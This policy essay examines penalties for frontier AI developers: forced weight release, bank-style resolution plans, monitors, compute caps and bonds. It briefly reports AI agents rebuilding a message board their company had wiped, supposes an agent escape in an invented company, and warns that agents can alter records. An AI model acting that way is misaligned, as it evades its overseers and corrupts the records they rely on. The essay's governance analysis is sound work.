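The direct loss falls on the company's owners, who can replace the managers responsible. Much of this loss is a transfer, as with a fine, because customers pay less and competitors earn more. But the size of the loss may still frighten officials. If release cut OpenAI's $852 billion valuation by a quarter, investors would lose $213 billion, and the suppliers who had borrowed to build its data centres would worry about their contracts. Release therefore helps much more when a developer is important because many people use its model than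 when it is important because of its economic ties.

Competitors would have a reason to demand enforcement. Meta does not appear to have sued when the government stopped enforcing the TikTok ban, although it stood to gain users. A law on forced release could entitle competitors to a copy of the model once a court had found a violation, and a competitor that was denied its copy could point to a concrete loss. Small developers and cloud companies without a stake in the offender would probably push hardest for enforcement, since other frontier developers might fear setting a precedent for the forced release of their own models. The prospect of getting a copy would also encourage competitors to make weak accusations, which is another reason to have a court decide whether a violation occurred.

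### The AT&T decree of 1956

Governments have occasionally forced a dominant company to share its technology. In 1949 the US Justice Department sued to separate AT&T, which ran most of the country's telephone system, from its equipment maker, Western Electric. The Defense Department opposed a break-up because AT&T did important military work. The case ended in January 1956 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court makes binding. AT&T kept Western Electric but had to stay out of most other industries. It also had to license its roughly 7,800 existing patents without royalties and provide technical information to licensees for a fee.

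Watzinger, Fackler, Nagler and colleagues (2020), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, studied what other companies did with the patents, which came from AT&T's research arm, Bell Labs. They matched each Bell patent with patents from the same year and technical field that inventors had cited equally often before the lawsuit, then counted how often other companies' later patents cited each group. After the decree, citations to Bell's patents rose by about 17% relative to the matched patents, mostly because young and small companies cited them more.

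The increase occurred only outside telecommunications. AT&T bought its telephone equipment from Western Electric, so a rival with a free licence still had almost nobody to sell to. Releasing an AI model might similarly lead to the most new products in fields where the offender does not control access to customers. It would do less for competition among chatbots if the offender controlled how people reach them.

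The decree supports the idea that officials will accept compulsory licensing when they won't accept a harsher remedy. But patents are public, so licensing them reveals no secrets. American patents also lasted 17 years at the time, and many of AT&T's still had years left when the seven-year lawsuit ended. Frontier models, by contrast, lose their value within months, when a newer model appears, according to Schneier on Security.

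### The Google search remedy of 2025

Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search. In September 2025 he ordered it to share some of its search index, and some data on how people use its results, with "qualified competitors", which must meet security standards and must not endanger national security. Google does not have to share its advertising data, and it has to provide the index data only once, so competitors can't keep copying its work.

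The judge refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser. He also declined to ban its payments to companies such as Apple for featuring its search engine, partly because losing the money would hurt those companies and their customers. He chose milder measures instead, including data sharing. Google appealed in January 2026 and asked him to suspend the data sharing in the meantime. The government had filed the case in October 2020, so the remedy took almost five years even before the appeal.

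### How quickly a lead disappears

A company loses little if it has to release a model that is no better than those people can already download. Suppose its lead over open models is worth v a month and lasts T months. If it releases the model after t months, it loses at most

v × (T − t)

and loses nothing once t reaches T. The actual loss is probably smaller, because some customers would stay for the company's support, reputation or other products. With an invented value of $2 billion a month, the maximum losses are:

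| Release after | If the lead lasts six months | If the lead lasts three months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 months | $12 billion | $6 billion |
| 1 month | $10 billion | $4 billion |
| 3 months | $6 billion | $0 |
| 6 months | $0 | $0 |

Estimates of closed models' real lead over open models vary. In November 2024, the research institute Epoch AI estimated that open models lagged by about a year. In October 2025, it estimated an average lag of about three months on its index of model capabilities. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, from the summer of 2026, says that the closed frontier has been about six months ahead for several years, but gives no measurement. Open models may look closer than they are if their developers train them to do well on benchmarks.

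Consider again the company that gains $2 billion by skipping a safety test, with a 50% chance that the regulator finds out and an 80% chance that officials then impose the penalty. To deter it, the penalty must exceed

$2 billion ÷ (0.5 × 0.8) = $5 billion

With a six-month lead, the company would have to release the model within three and a half months to lose that much. With a three-month lead, it would have to release it within about two weeks.

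Authorities rarely act within weeks. California took almost four months just to sue OpenAI, and the European Commission took two years to fine X. By then the model might be worth nothing to a competitor, whereas a $10 billion fine is still $10 billion two years later, and a court can add interest. Ordering release is a poor way to take away the profits of a short lead unless the court can decide within weeks.

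Legislators could avoid the delay problem by making the company publish its best model on the day of the judgment, whichever model it used in the violation. That would restore the full $12 billion loss however long the case took. But the company may have built the newer model lawfully, and releasing it would give the public a more powerful system. Legislators could instead require the company to publish its training methods, which may stay useful for longer than any one model. Publishing them would help foreign developers as much as domestic ones.

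The order would not penalize a developer that already publishes its weights, such as DeepSeek. If two companies committed the same violation, only the one with a closed model would suffer. A closed developer could also publish a model voluntarily during the investigation and get some credit for it. When OpenAI was planning an open model in 2025, Curran thought it might make the company's paid services more attractive to business customers.

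### Why danger makes the threat less believable

A company cannot undo the release of its model. *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (Axios, July 2026) reports Amodei's argument that after a release, developers can no longer revoke access, update safeguards or prevent misuse. Supporters of open models see this lack of central control as an advantage. Tech Policy Press notes that people can sometimes remove an open model's safeguards within minutes, but that closed models are not immune to such tampering.

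Both the company's loss and the danger to the public depend largely on how far the model is ahead of those anyone can already download. Suppose officials valued making an example of a company at $5 billion. If releasing its model would do $500 million of expected harm, they would order the release. If there were a 1% chance that the model would enable an attack costing $1 trillion, the expected harm would be $10 billion, and they would not order it. Companies with dangerous models can work this out, so the threat deters them least.

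In June 2026 the Commerce Department required a licence before Anthropic's own foreign employees could use Mythos 5. It could hardly order Anthropic to publish the model's weights. After the Hugging Face breach, a release order would have given the public the agents that carried it out.

Astral Codex Ten is less worried about open models in general. It argues that most would-be bioterrorists are incompetent, that AI would probably cause small disasters before large ones, and that governments would react quickly to the small ones. It also argues that if closed AI systems are aligned (they reliably act as intended) and open ones are dangerous, the six-month gap between them would give the closed systems time to warn people and prepare for the danger. Forcing a company to release a frontier model would remove that gap, so even someone who accepts the argument could oppose the penalty.

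If a developer has kept its weights secret, releasing them would also help foreign competitors, including Chinese laboratories. The programmer Willison notes that Amodei answered the industry letter by stressing the risk that authoritarian governments will build more powerful models than the United States. Straub thinks release would instead protect American companies, because a foreign partner may already have a copy of an algorithm that the FTC orders an American company to delete. That makes sense for an algorithm that has already spread abroad.

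Competitors might gain little from the release, since they can already train on a closed model's answers, a technique called distillation, and open models are only a few months behind. Still, officials who value a developer for its strategic importance will be reluctant to give up even a few months' lead.

A release order is better suited to violations that have little to do with a model's dangers, such as unlawful data collection. But a model can reproduce parts of its training data, so publishing it could spread the material that the company misused. If the New York Times wins its case against OpenAI, it is unlikely to want the company to publish a model trained on its articles. *On the modification and revocation of open source licences* (2024) adds that nobody knows how the FTC would treat a company that published a model under an irrevocable licence and was then ordered to delete it.

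Lawmakers would also have to decide who pays if someone uses a released model to cause a disaster. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit concerned with AI risk, would make any developer that releases weights strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm for five years. If that rule applied to forced releases, the company could have to pay for harm that resulted from the government's order, but exempting the company could leave victims with no one to sue.

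### Trade secrets and the Takings Clause

A developer's weights are valuable partly because they are secret. The US Constitution's Takings Clause requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use, and the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that the clause protects trade secrets. Monsanto had given regulators confidential data on its pesticides. The Court ruled that disclosing the data could be a taking if Monsanto had submitted it while the law promised confidentiality, but not if Monsanto had submitted it after a new law warned companies that it could be disclosed.

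Congress would therefore have a stronger legal position if it announced the release penalty before a company trained its model. But in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court said that selling produce is not a special benefit that the government may make conditional on giving up property. A developer could argue that selling software is no different. If the developer won and the government had to pay it the full $10 billion it had lost from the release, the order would no longer punish the developer.

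The government would reply that a penalty is not a taking, just as a fine is not. It would then have to defend the size of the penalty. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), a traveller failed to report that he was carrying $357,144 in cash out of the country. The Supreme Court ruled that confiscating all of it would be grossly disproportionate to his offence. A developer that had to give up a $10 billion lead because it failed to file a safety report could cite this case, especially in California, where the maximum fine is $1 million. However, the ruling concerned payments to the government, so it may not apply to a release that earns the government nothing.

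AT&T agreed to license its patents without royalties. A lower court had earlier tried to impose such licences on a glass machinery company, but the Supreme Court objected in *Hartford-Empire Co. v. United States* (1945) that a company does not have to give its valid patents to the public merely because it has abused them. Regulators can therefore obtain a forced release more easily in a settlement than at trial, but a company will agree to it only if it fears something worse.

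Agencies would also need a clear legal basis to order a release, and even the FTC's deletion orders rest on settlements that no company has challenged. Copyright law gives judges a little more room. They may order the destruction "or other reasonable disposition" of unlawful copies, as the review in Jotwell notes, but they would have to stretch that phrase to cover publication. *Governing AI R&D* (2025) discusses the constitutional limits on stopping companies from sharing dangerous AI research. If courts treat weights as speech, an order to publish them could raise the opposite problem, compelled speech.

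### Speed and due process

Release costs the company most in the first weeks after a violation, when the evidence is usually weakest. Suppose a court has to decide after one month, and its release orders are right 80% of the time. One in five companies ordered to release a model would wrongly lose a lead worth up to $10 billion. If the court waits two years for a full trial and an appeal, it will make fewer mistakes, but by then the release will cost the company nothing.

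American courts can act before a final judgment, but the party asking them to must show that it is likely to win and would otherwise suffer irreparable harm. A developer could reply that release would itself be irreparable, because a court can order a wrongful fine refunded but can't undo the release of a model. An appeals court would have good reason to suspend the order, since an appeal would have little point once the weights were public.

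A cautious legislature could let courts quickly order reversible measures, such as forbidding the company to delete the weights or advertise the model, but let them order the weights released only after the last appeal. That would be fair to the company, but the company would have little to fear from such a late release.

### Older models, escrow and vetted recipients

Releasing a model that the company has already replaced would be much safer than releasing its current one. *Thoughts on open source AI* suggests that nobody should publish a system until its developer has determined and disclosed the threats it would enable, and adds that GPT-5's weights would hardly be a catastrophic risk in 2100. Officials could easily order such a release, and it would help customers who had built software around a model the company was about to retire. But the company would lose almost nothing by releasing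 the model if open models were already as good.

Developers could place encrypted weights in escrow with a trustee before any violation and divide the key among, say, a court, a regulator and an auditor, so that any two could decrypt them. The company could then not delay the release by claiming technical difficulties or destroying the weights. However, escrow would not shorten the trial, and the trustee would attract thieves. Releasing the weights automatically after a missed deadline would make the threat very credible, but the release would go ahead even if the model had since turned out to be dangerous.

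A court could license the weights only to competitors that met security standards, as Judge Mehta did with Google's data. The offender would lose much of its lead without the public getting the model. Three competitors selling the same model would probably be enough to push its price down sharply. The court could also end a licence, although it would struggle to recover what the recipients had learned.

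Every additional recipient makes a leak more likely. If each has a 2% chance a year of losing the weights to a thief, the chance of at least one theft is

1 − 0.98³ = 6%

with three recipients and 18% with ten. The court would have to choose enough recipients to create competition and few enough to keep the weights secure. The most secure candidates would often be other frontier developers, so the remedy could strengthen companies that are themselves hard to punish.

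A public licence that restricts who may use the model cannot replace vetting the recipients. Meta's licence for Llama 3.2 excluded companies with more than 700 million monthly users, according to Lawfare, and a court could write similar terms to exclude particular users or uses. But *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) questions whether developers could enforce such terms in court, and notes that many people have broken the licences of image models without facing a private lawsuit. It also describes staged release, in which the developer gives more people access as it learns how they use the model. A court could order release to two or three competitors first, then to others if nothing went wrong.

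**Access for safety researchers.** The order could require the offender to let independent researchers study its weights on secure computers. The offender would lose few sales, so this would be a weak punishment, but it might improve deterrence by helping the regulator find later violations. If the chance of detection rose from 50% to 70%, the expected loss from the $8 billion penalty in the earlier example would rise from $3.2 billion to almost $4.5 billion. The small models that *Position* recommends would be safer to share than the full weights, but researchers would have to check that a fault in the large model also appeared in the small one.

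A court can also take away a company's lead without giving the model to anyone. *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* (2026) borrows the "head-start" injunction from trade secret law, which bars the company from using the model for as long as lawful development would have taken. If a company gained eight days by skipping a safety test, it would have to withdraw the model for eight days, or 16 if regulators catch only half of all violations. Customers coped with the loss of Fable 5 for 18 days in June 2026, though few depended on it yet. A suspension of this length would be easier to order than publication, and a court could lift it early if it found it had made a mistake.

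## Bank resolution plans and what an AI version would need

A shutdown, a deletion order or a public release can hurt many people besides the offender. An authority could instead remove a company's managers and keep its service running. Bank regulators have done this for decades, and since 2008 they have required the largest banks to plan for it. Banks also provide the best evidence that officials sometimes spare a company because punishing it would hurt others.

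### From Continental Illinois to the 2008 rescues

The unnamed bank in Frazier's article in The Fulcrum matches Continental Illinois, which became the country's largest commercial and industrial lender before a run in May 1984. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, promised to protect all of Continental's depositors and general creditors, including the uninsured. Regulators feared for about 2,300 smaller banks that had money in Continental. That September, the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, told Congress that the government could not let any of the 11 largest banks fail. A congressman replied that this was a new kind of bank, called "too big to fail".

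Continental's owners and top managers still suffered from its failure. The FDIC took about 80% of the shares and replaced the managers, while customers kept their accounts. Officials may also have overestimated the danger to smaller banks. Congressional staff later calculated that 27 of them would have become insolvent if Continental's creditors had lost 60 cents on the dollar, and none if the loss had been 10 cents.

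Prosecutors learned to fear collateral harm after the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen. The Justice Department indicted the firm in March 2002 because its staff had shredded documents about its client Enron. Clients left, a jury convicted the firm in June, and by the end of August it had stopped auditing public companies. It had employed about 28,000 people in the United States, most of whom had nothing to do with Enron. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005.

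Andersen's collapse may be a poor guide to what happens to other companies. The legal scholar Gabriel Markoff (2013) looked for public companies that failed because of a criminal conviction between 2001 and 2010 and found none. An auditor sells its reputation for honesty, so an indictment damages it more than it would damage a bank or a software company.

In September 2008 the government let the investment bank Lehman Brothers go bankrupt. According to Project Syndicate's *The Making of Lehman Brothers II*, the failure started a cascade that nearly destroyed the financial system. The Federal Reserve lent the insurer AIG $85 billion the day after the bankruptcy, and the Treasury later invested about $245 billion in banks, eventually getting back more than it had put in. Seeing what could happen when they let a large firm fail probably made officials more cautious about prosecuting one.

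### HSBC and the attorney general's admission

In December 2012 HSBC admitted that its weak controls had let drug traffickers launder at least $881 million and that it had violated American sanctions. It paid $1.9 billion, and the Justice Department agreed to drop the charges if the bank complied for five years with a deferred prosecution agreement that required an outside monitor.

Attorney General Eric Holder told senators in March 2013 that some banks had grown so large that "it does become difficult for us to prosecute them". He worried that criminal charges might harm the national or even the world economy. He later denied that any bank was too big to jail.

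Internal records support his first statement. In 2016, Republican staff of a House committee reported that the department's money-laundering section had recommended prosecuting HSBC, and that senior officials, including Holder, overruled it because they feared the effect on the financial system. The report came from Holder's political opponents, but it fits his own testimony. No comparable records have appeared about OpenAI.

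A nearly automatic penalty may have contributed to the decision. If a court convicts a national bank of money laundering, the Comptroller must open a hearing on revoking its charter. Prosecutors can prevent the hearing only by not securing a conviction, so a rule meant to make punishment firmer can make prosecutors more lenient. A law that automatically banned an AI developer's models after a conviction would give prosecutors the same reason not to seek one.

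### The guilty pleas of 2014

Fourteen months after Holder's testimony, Credit Suisse pleaded guilty to helping Americans evade taxes and agreed to pay $2.6 billion. BNP Paribas soon pleaded guilty to violating sanctions on Sudan, Iran and Cuba, and paid almost $9 billion. New York's financial regulator also barred BNP from clearing certain dollar payments, mainly for its oil and gas business, throughout 2015. Neither bank collapsed and no panic followed. Prosecutors could evidently convict a very large bank without causing a crisis.

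Regulators had softened the consequences. A conviction would normally have stopped Credit Suisse from advising American mutual funds, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) waived that ban on the day of the plea. The Labor Department let both banks keep managing pension money under an exemption that convicted firms usually lose. BNP had six months to arrange for other banks to clear the affected payments. Kara Stein, an SEC commissioner, had objected to a similar waiver for another bank that spring, warning that some firms were becoming "too big to bar".

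The waivers made the convictions a weaker punishment but easier to obtain, because prosecutors no longer had to worry about harming fund investors and pensioners. The waivers also let Credit Suisse keep earning fees from the customers they protected, which was a drawback. BNP's six months of notice seem a better model, because customers had time to prepare and the bank still lost the business for a year.

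### How the bank reforms work

Zhang (2026), in the *Iowa Law Review*, examines two tools that the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created for handling the failure of a very large financial company. The company must write a resolution plan, or living will, showing how it could go through ordinary bankruptcy without endangering the financial system. If bankruptcy would be too dangerous, the government can use its "orderly liquidation authority", which lets the FDIC take over the company with emergency funding.

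A resolution plan identifies the services that must continue, such as payments, and the staff, computer systems and contracts behind each one. If the Federal Reserve and the FDIC both find that a plan is not credible and the bank does not correct it, they can restrict the bank's growth and eventually make it sell businesses. In 2016 the two agencies rejected the plans of five of the eight largest American banks. They then restricted Wells Fargo's expansion for four months until it fixed the remaining faults. ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies release ‘living wills’ for largest banks* (2025) reports that the eight largest domestic banks and 56 foreign ones had to file plans in July 2025.

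Large banks must also issue debt that can absorb losses. A bank with $1,000 billion in assets might owe $840 billion to depositors and other protected creditors and $100 billion to bondholders who have accepted the risk of losses, which leaves $60 billion for shareholders. If the bank loses $80 billion, the shareholders lose their $60 billion, the bondholders lose the other $20 billion, and the depositors lose nothing. The authority then converts the bondholders' remaining $80 billion into shares, which gives the bank new capital.

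In the last step, the FDIC moves the useful assets and contracts into a temporary "bridge company" and leaves the old shares and much of the debt behind. As PolicyRisk's *Orderly Liquidation Authority* explains, shareholders and creditors are supposed to bear the losses instead of the public. The FDIC removes the managers responsible for the failure and runs the bridge company until it can sell the business or wind it down. If the failing company objects to the takeover and a federal judge doesn't rule within 24 hours, the takeover goes ahead automatically.

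### What happened when banks failed in 2023

In 2021 the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, published an evaluation of these reforms. It used an index of how fully each country had adopted resolution powers, tracked banks' capital and credit ratings, and estimated how much more cheaply large banks could borrow because lenders expected a rescue. For one such estimate, it compared the price of insuring a bank's debt with the price implied by the bank's shares.

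Large banks' capital ratios had roughly doubled since 2011, and rating agencies were assuming less government support. The banks' borrowing advantage had fallen from its crisis peak but had not disappeared. The evaluation is useful evidence about bailouts but did not measure whether prosecutors had become more willing to punish large banks.

Two years later, customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion in a day and tried to take out another $100 billion the next morning. The FDIC closed the bank, appointed a new chief executive and ran it as a bridge bank for two weeks before selling it. The government also guaranteed all deposits, including those above the $250,000 insurance limit. Zhang observes that nobody seemed to bother with living wills or orderly liquidation during the panic. The FDIC relied instead on its older powers over insured banks.

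Credit Suisse, the bank that had pleaded guilty in 2014, tested the reforms more directly. It had a resolution plan and a large stock of bonds that could absorb losses. But in March 2023, instead of using the plan, Swiss officials arranged over a weekend for its rival UBS to buy it. They wrote off about 16 billion francs of its riskiest bonds and promised to cover up to 9 billion francs of UBS's losses, and the central bank provided large loans. Shareholders still received 3 billion francs. Karin Keller-Sutter, the finance minister, said that following the plan to the letter would have caused an international financial crisis.

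UBS gave up the guarantee that August without using it, so the sale may have been the better choice. But the sale left Switzerland with one enormous bank instead of two large ones. It also showed that officials may not trust an untested plan in an emergency, even after years of preparation. An AI developer could reasonably expect officials to distrust an unrehearsed plan too.

### The cap on Wells Fargo

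The Federal Reserve imposed a severe penalty on Wells Fargo that hardly affected its customers. The bank's employees, under pressure to meet sales targets, had opened as many as 3.5 million accounts that customers may not have authorized. In February 2018 the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets, until it improved its management and controls. Wells Fargo also agreed to replace four directors. The cap lasted until June 2025.

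Customers could still use their accounts and borrow money, but the bank had less room for new business. When small companies needed emergency loans in April 2020, the Federal Reserve exempted only those loans from the cap.

The cap probably cost Wells Fargo far more than its fines. If its assets would otherwise have grown by 4% a year, they would have been about $616 billion larger after seven years. At an annual profit of 1% of assets, the missed growth would have earned the bank roughly $24 billion over those seven years. By comparison, it paid $3 billion in 2020 to settle criminal and civil investigations into the accounts.

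The Federal Reserve could keep the cap on Wells Fargo for so long partly because few people outside the bank had a strong reason to demand its removal. The cap also gave the bank a continuing reason to improve.

### Rules for companies and published AI plans

A resolution plan covers a company's staff, contracts and computers as well as its models. It therefore suits the proposal in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) that the law target large developers instead of particular models. The paper's sample rule covers any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of advanced general-purpose AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare developers to banks because a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product dangerous overnight, whereas a drug rarely changes after it leaves the factory.

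The duties could range from disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear plants receive. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't endorse a particular set of duties or propose resolution plans. They answer the objection that a company could split its spending among subsidiaries by saying that courts already have ways to treat related companies as one. But research spending is a poor guide to which developers need a resolution plan, because a laboratory can spend billions before it has many customers. A threshold for such plans should also count the essential services that rely on the company.

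The most detailed published plan for AI companies appears to be *The Won't Get Fooled Again Act*, a proposal from the advocacy group New Consensus. A council of agency heads would designate companies whose services are critical and hard to replace. These companies would have to place code in escrow and write continuity procedures in advance. If one failed, a new federal agency would remove its management and run it as a "bridge entity". The agency could forbid anyone to delete the company's model weights. Levies on the industry would pay for the system. A failed laboratory would eventually become a public research institute.

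The New Consensus plan, like the nationalization proposal on Schneier on Security, applies to companies that are failing financially, not to solvent ones that break the law. It would wipe out the shareholders, which is easier to justify when their shares are already worthless. Wiping out a solvent company's shareholders would probably require compensating them, so a plan for punishing violations should let them keep their shares. Designating a company could also lead lenders to expect a government rescue, unless the law clearly ruled that out.

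### Replacing the managers of an invented company

Larkfield is an invented developer whose models run in thousands of hospitals, banks and public agencies. A court finds that its executives hid an AI agent's escape and had staff falsify the incident reports. The company is solvent, but a statute lets the court replace the executives with an administrator for up to a year. During that time, shareholders keep their shares but cannot choose the management. Larkfield had to file a plan for such a takeover and rehearse it.

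**The weights.** Larkfield still owns its weights, but the administrator takes control of the accounts that give access to them. *Certified Safe* (2024) describes a model's weights as in effect a single computer file, so they can be handed over quickly, but a departing executive could delete them just as quickly. The plan therefore places an encrypted copy with an outside custodian, who regularly checks that it matches the model in use. *Proof of Retention* puts the cost of storing a model's weights, with spare copies, at well under 0.1% of the cost of training it.

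Two cloud companies continue to run Larkfield's computers. Their contracts might let them leave when the management changes, so the plan requires a clause that keeps them in place for a year as long as Larkfield pays its bills. Regulators made large banks add a similar but much shorter pause on termination to many of their financial contracts. The administrator also needs the right to withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous. *Deployment Corrections* (2023) recommends that customer contracts allow for this and that the developer offer a substitute, such as an earlier model.

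**The staff.** In jhallard, in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, a former technical worker at a frontier laboratory warns that a government can replace leaders but cannot make researchers stay or work hard. Many of them are rich, and California lets them move to a rival at will. But Larkfield needs its researchers mainly to build new models. To serve its existing customers, it needs the engineers who keep the models running, the security and misuse teams, and customer support. If these are 600 people who earn an average of $600,000 a year, a bonus of half a year's pay for staying would cost

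600 × $300,000 = $180 million

That is three days of Larkfield's revenue. If many researchers left anyway, customers would keep the current models but might later switch to better ones. Shareholders would bear much of that loss, though a government that valued Larkfield's research would lose too.

Larkfield pays for its own administration. It has $10 billion in cash, and its largest financial problem is the computing power it has reserved for training, which it must pay for even if the administrator halts new training.

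| Millions of dollars a day | All customers stay | A fifth leave |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 60 | 48 |
| Computing for customers | 30 | 24 |
| Staff and other costs | 10 | 10 |
| Computing reserved for training | 40 | 40 |
| Shortfall | 20 | 26 |

The cash would last 500 days if every customer stayed and about 385 days if a fifth left. Larkfield needs about $9.5 billion, plus the bonuses, to be sure of surviving the year in the second case. The law could require it to hold that much in reserve or to negotiate the right to give up some of the computers. Without either, the administrator might have to ask the government for money, and punishing Larkfield would then lead to the rescue officials wanted to avoid.

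**Security.** The existing team keeps guarding the weights, and the administrator cancels the former executives' access within the hour. Staff will be getting unusual requests from people they have never met, and a thief could exploit the confusion. The plan therefore names the few newcomers who may receive access and requires two people to approve any copying. *Certified Safe* cites RAND research suggesting that even heavy spending on security might not keep out a determined state, so government specialists should watch the network during the handover.

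The administrator must also watch Larkfield's own AI agents. *Who Can Say No?* reports that during OpenAI's July incident, the company wiped a message board its agents were using and the agents built another. *The Law of Stop* (2026) warns that records an agent can alter remain vulnerable even if someone later stops the agent. The administrator should therefore copy the records to outside storage before changing anything else.

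The penalty falls partly on the people who made the decision. In the earlier example, a company gained $2 billion by skipping a safety test. A chief executive who owned 2% of it would gain $40 million. If removal cost her $500 million in unvested shares, and there was a 50% chance of detection and then an 80% chance that the penalty was imposed, her expected loss would be $200 million. The statute would have to stop the company from compensating her afterwards.

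### Easier and harder than with a bank

A bank can run out of money in a day because each depositor wants to withdraw before the others do. Larkfield's customers have no such reason to rush, because if one hospital moves to a rival, the others still have a working model. The administrator therefore has weeks to reassure them. Furman's doubts about comparing AI companies to banks are a reason for optimism here because they concern how far financial losses would spread.

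Larkfield is also solvent, so nobody has to decide over a weekend which creditors lose money. The company keeps operating in the meantime, so the court can hold a proper trial before removing anyone. Delay weakens this sanction less than it weakens an order to publish a model. Guilty executives might resign before the verdict, but a court could still make them forfeit their shares.

A greater problem is that no agency has ever run a frontier developer. By contrast, New Consensus notes that the FDIC has handled more than 500 bank failures since 2008. The FDIC also has examiners, an insurance fund and familiar procedures. Most people qualified to run Larkfield work for its rivals or own shares in them. A regulator could recruit a small standby team and rehearse handovers with it, but the team would need people who could judge whether a new model was safe.

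Selling the business would be harder too. The most capable buyers would be other frontier developers, and a sale to one would concentrate the industry further, as the sale to UBS concentrated Swiss banking. Spencer Fane's *The New Distressed Asset* adds that a bankruptcy sale may not override European privacy law, so a buyer might be unable to use the customer data. Replacing only Larkfield's managers avoids most of these difficulties because the company keeps its data and contracts.

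jhallard expects automation to make developers less dependent on their researchers and leave more power with a few executives. Replacing those executives would then become easier and matter more. At present a long administration could badly weaken a laboratory, which is a good reason for a time limit.

### Backup suppliers for public services

A reliable continuity plan could encourage hospitals to neglect their own backups, because they would expect Larkfield's service to survive anything. Hospitals would still need those backups if the service had a technical failure or officials had to withdraw a model. *The Law of Stop* finds that existing continuity rules in health care, electricity and banking don't require organizations to be able to work without AI. It proposes a duty to maintain a defined minimum capacity without AI, such as enough to triage patients or authorize payments.

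*The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) argues that a written fallback plan is useless unless staff still know how to do the work without the AI system and practise doing it. It also recommends connecting to models through an interface that lets an organization change providers. A hospital could test its ability to switch by sending some routine work to a second provider every month.

A minimum-service duty would also reduce the spare computing power that rivals need. Suppose Larkfield handles 40% of the public sector's AI work and three rivals handle 20% each. To take over all of Larkfield's work, each rival would need about two-thirds more capacity. If essential services could manage on a quarter of their normal use of Larkfield's models, each rival would need only about 17% more. Governments could pay for that reserve in advance, as they do for spare electricity generation. This would make it easier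 both to withdraw a model and to punish its developer.

### Outside monitors

A monitor watches a company from the inside and reports to a court or regulator. HSBC had one for five years under its 2012 agreement, but American courts kept the monitor's main report secret, so outsiders couldn't judge how well the monitoring worked. A monitor of an AI developer should publish at least a summary, with security details removed.

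In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees, according to *Who Can Say No?*. Such access might reveal violations sooner, but a company that grants it voluntarily can usually withdraw it, while a court-appointed monitor is harder to remove. Khan (2026), who reviewed OpenAI's proposal for a federal framework, finds that most of the methods and assessor bodies needed for outside audits do not exist yet. Monitors could start with simpler questions, such as whether the company ran the tests it promised and reported every incident.

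Authorities can also set conditions when a company needs their approval. When OpenAI reorganized, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, obtained commitments on safety and on the use of charitable assets, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). Bonta had unusual power over OpenAI because it had begun as a charity, but he still ended up suing it a year later. He has less power over companies that were commercial from the start.

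### A cap on computing for new training

The closest equivalent to the Wells Fargo cap would limit the computing power a developer may use to train new models until it corrects the violation, but not the number of customers it may serve. Hospitals would keep the models they already had, so officials would have less reason to relent than with a market ban.

A training cap would hurt a developer much faster than the asset cap hurt Wells Fargo. If rivals quadrupled their computing power for training each year, and better methods tripled what every developer could get from the same computing power, rivals' effective training would grow twelvefold in a year and the capped developer's only threefold. A cap of a few months might therefore be enough.

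Measuring the computing power would be difficult. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should count computing used for failed training runs, for generating artificial training data, and for models that keep learning while in use. Developers would argue for the narrowest definition. A regulator could instead limit all computing except that used to answer customers' requests, and have the cloud companies report the figures. This limit would also restrict safety research, so the regulator would need to allow some computing for it.

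### Bonds posted in advance

A developer could also deposit money before releasing a model and lose some or all of it after a specified violation. If the law returned the deposit only after an auditor certified compliance, the government would keep the money if officials did nothing, and an official who wanted to be lenient would have to sign a decision to return it.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* considers whether developers could pay about $20 billion in damages, an amount insurers could feasibly cover all or a large part of. Anthropic held more than six times that amount in cash in June 2026. A bond from Anthropic would therefore matter more as a way to put the money beyond the company's control than as proof that it could pay. Lawfare is more concerned about developers that could not pay for the harm they caused, since competition already gives them a reason to neglect safety.

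If a company borrowed $20 billion at 10% and the deposit earned 4%, the bond would cost it

$20 billion × (10% − 4%) = $1.2 billion a year

Anthropic earns that much in about a week, but the cost would exclude most smaller developers. The size of the bond should therefore depend on how dangerous the model is, and insurers could post it for companies that lack the cash. The rules would also have to set partial forfeitures for minor violations, since officials would probably not keep all $20 billion over a late report.
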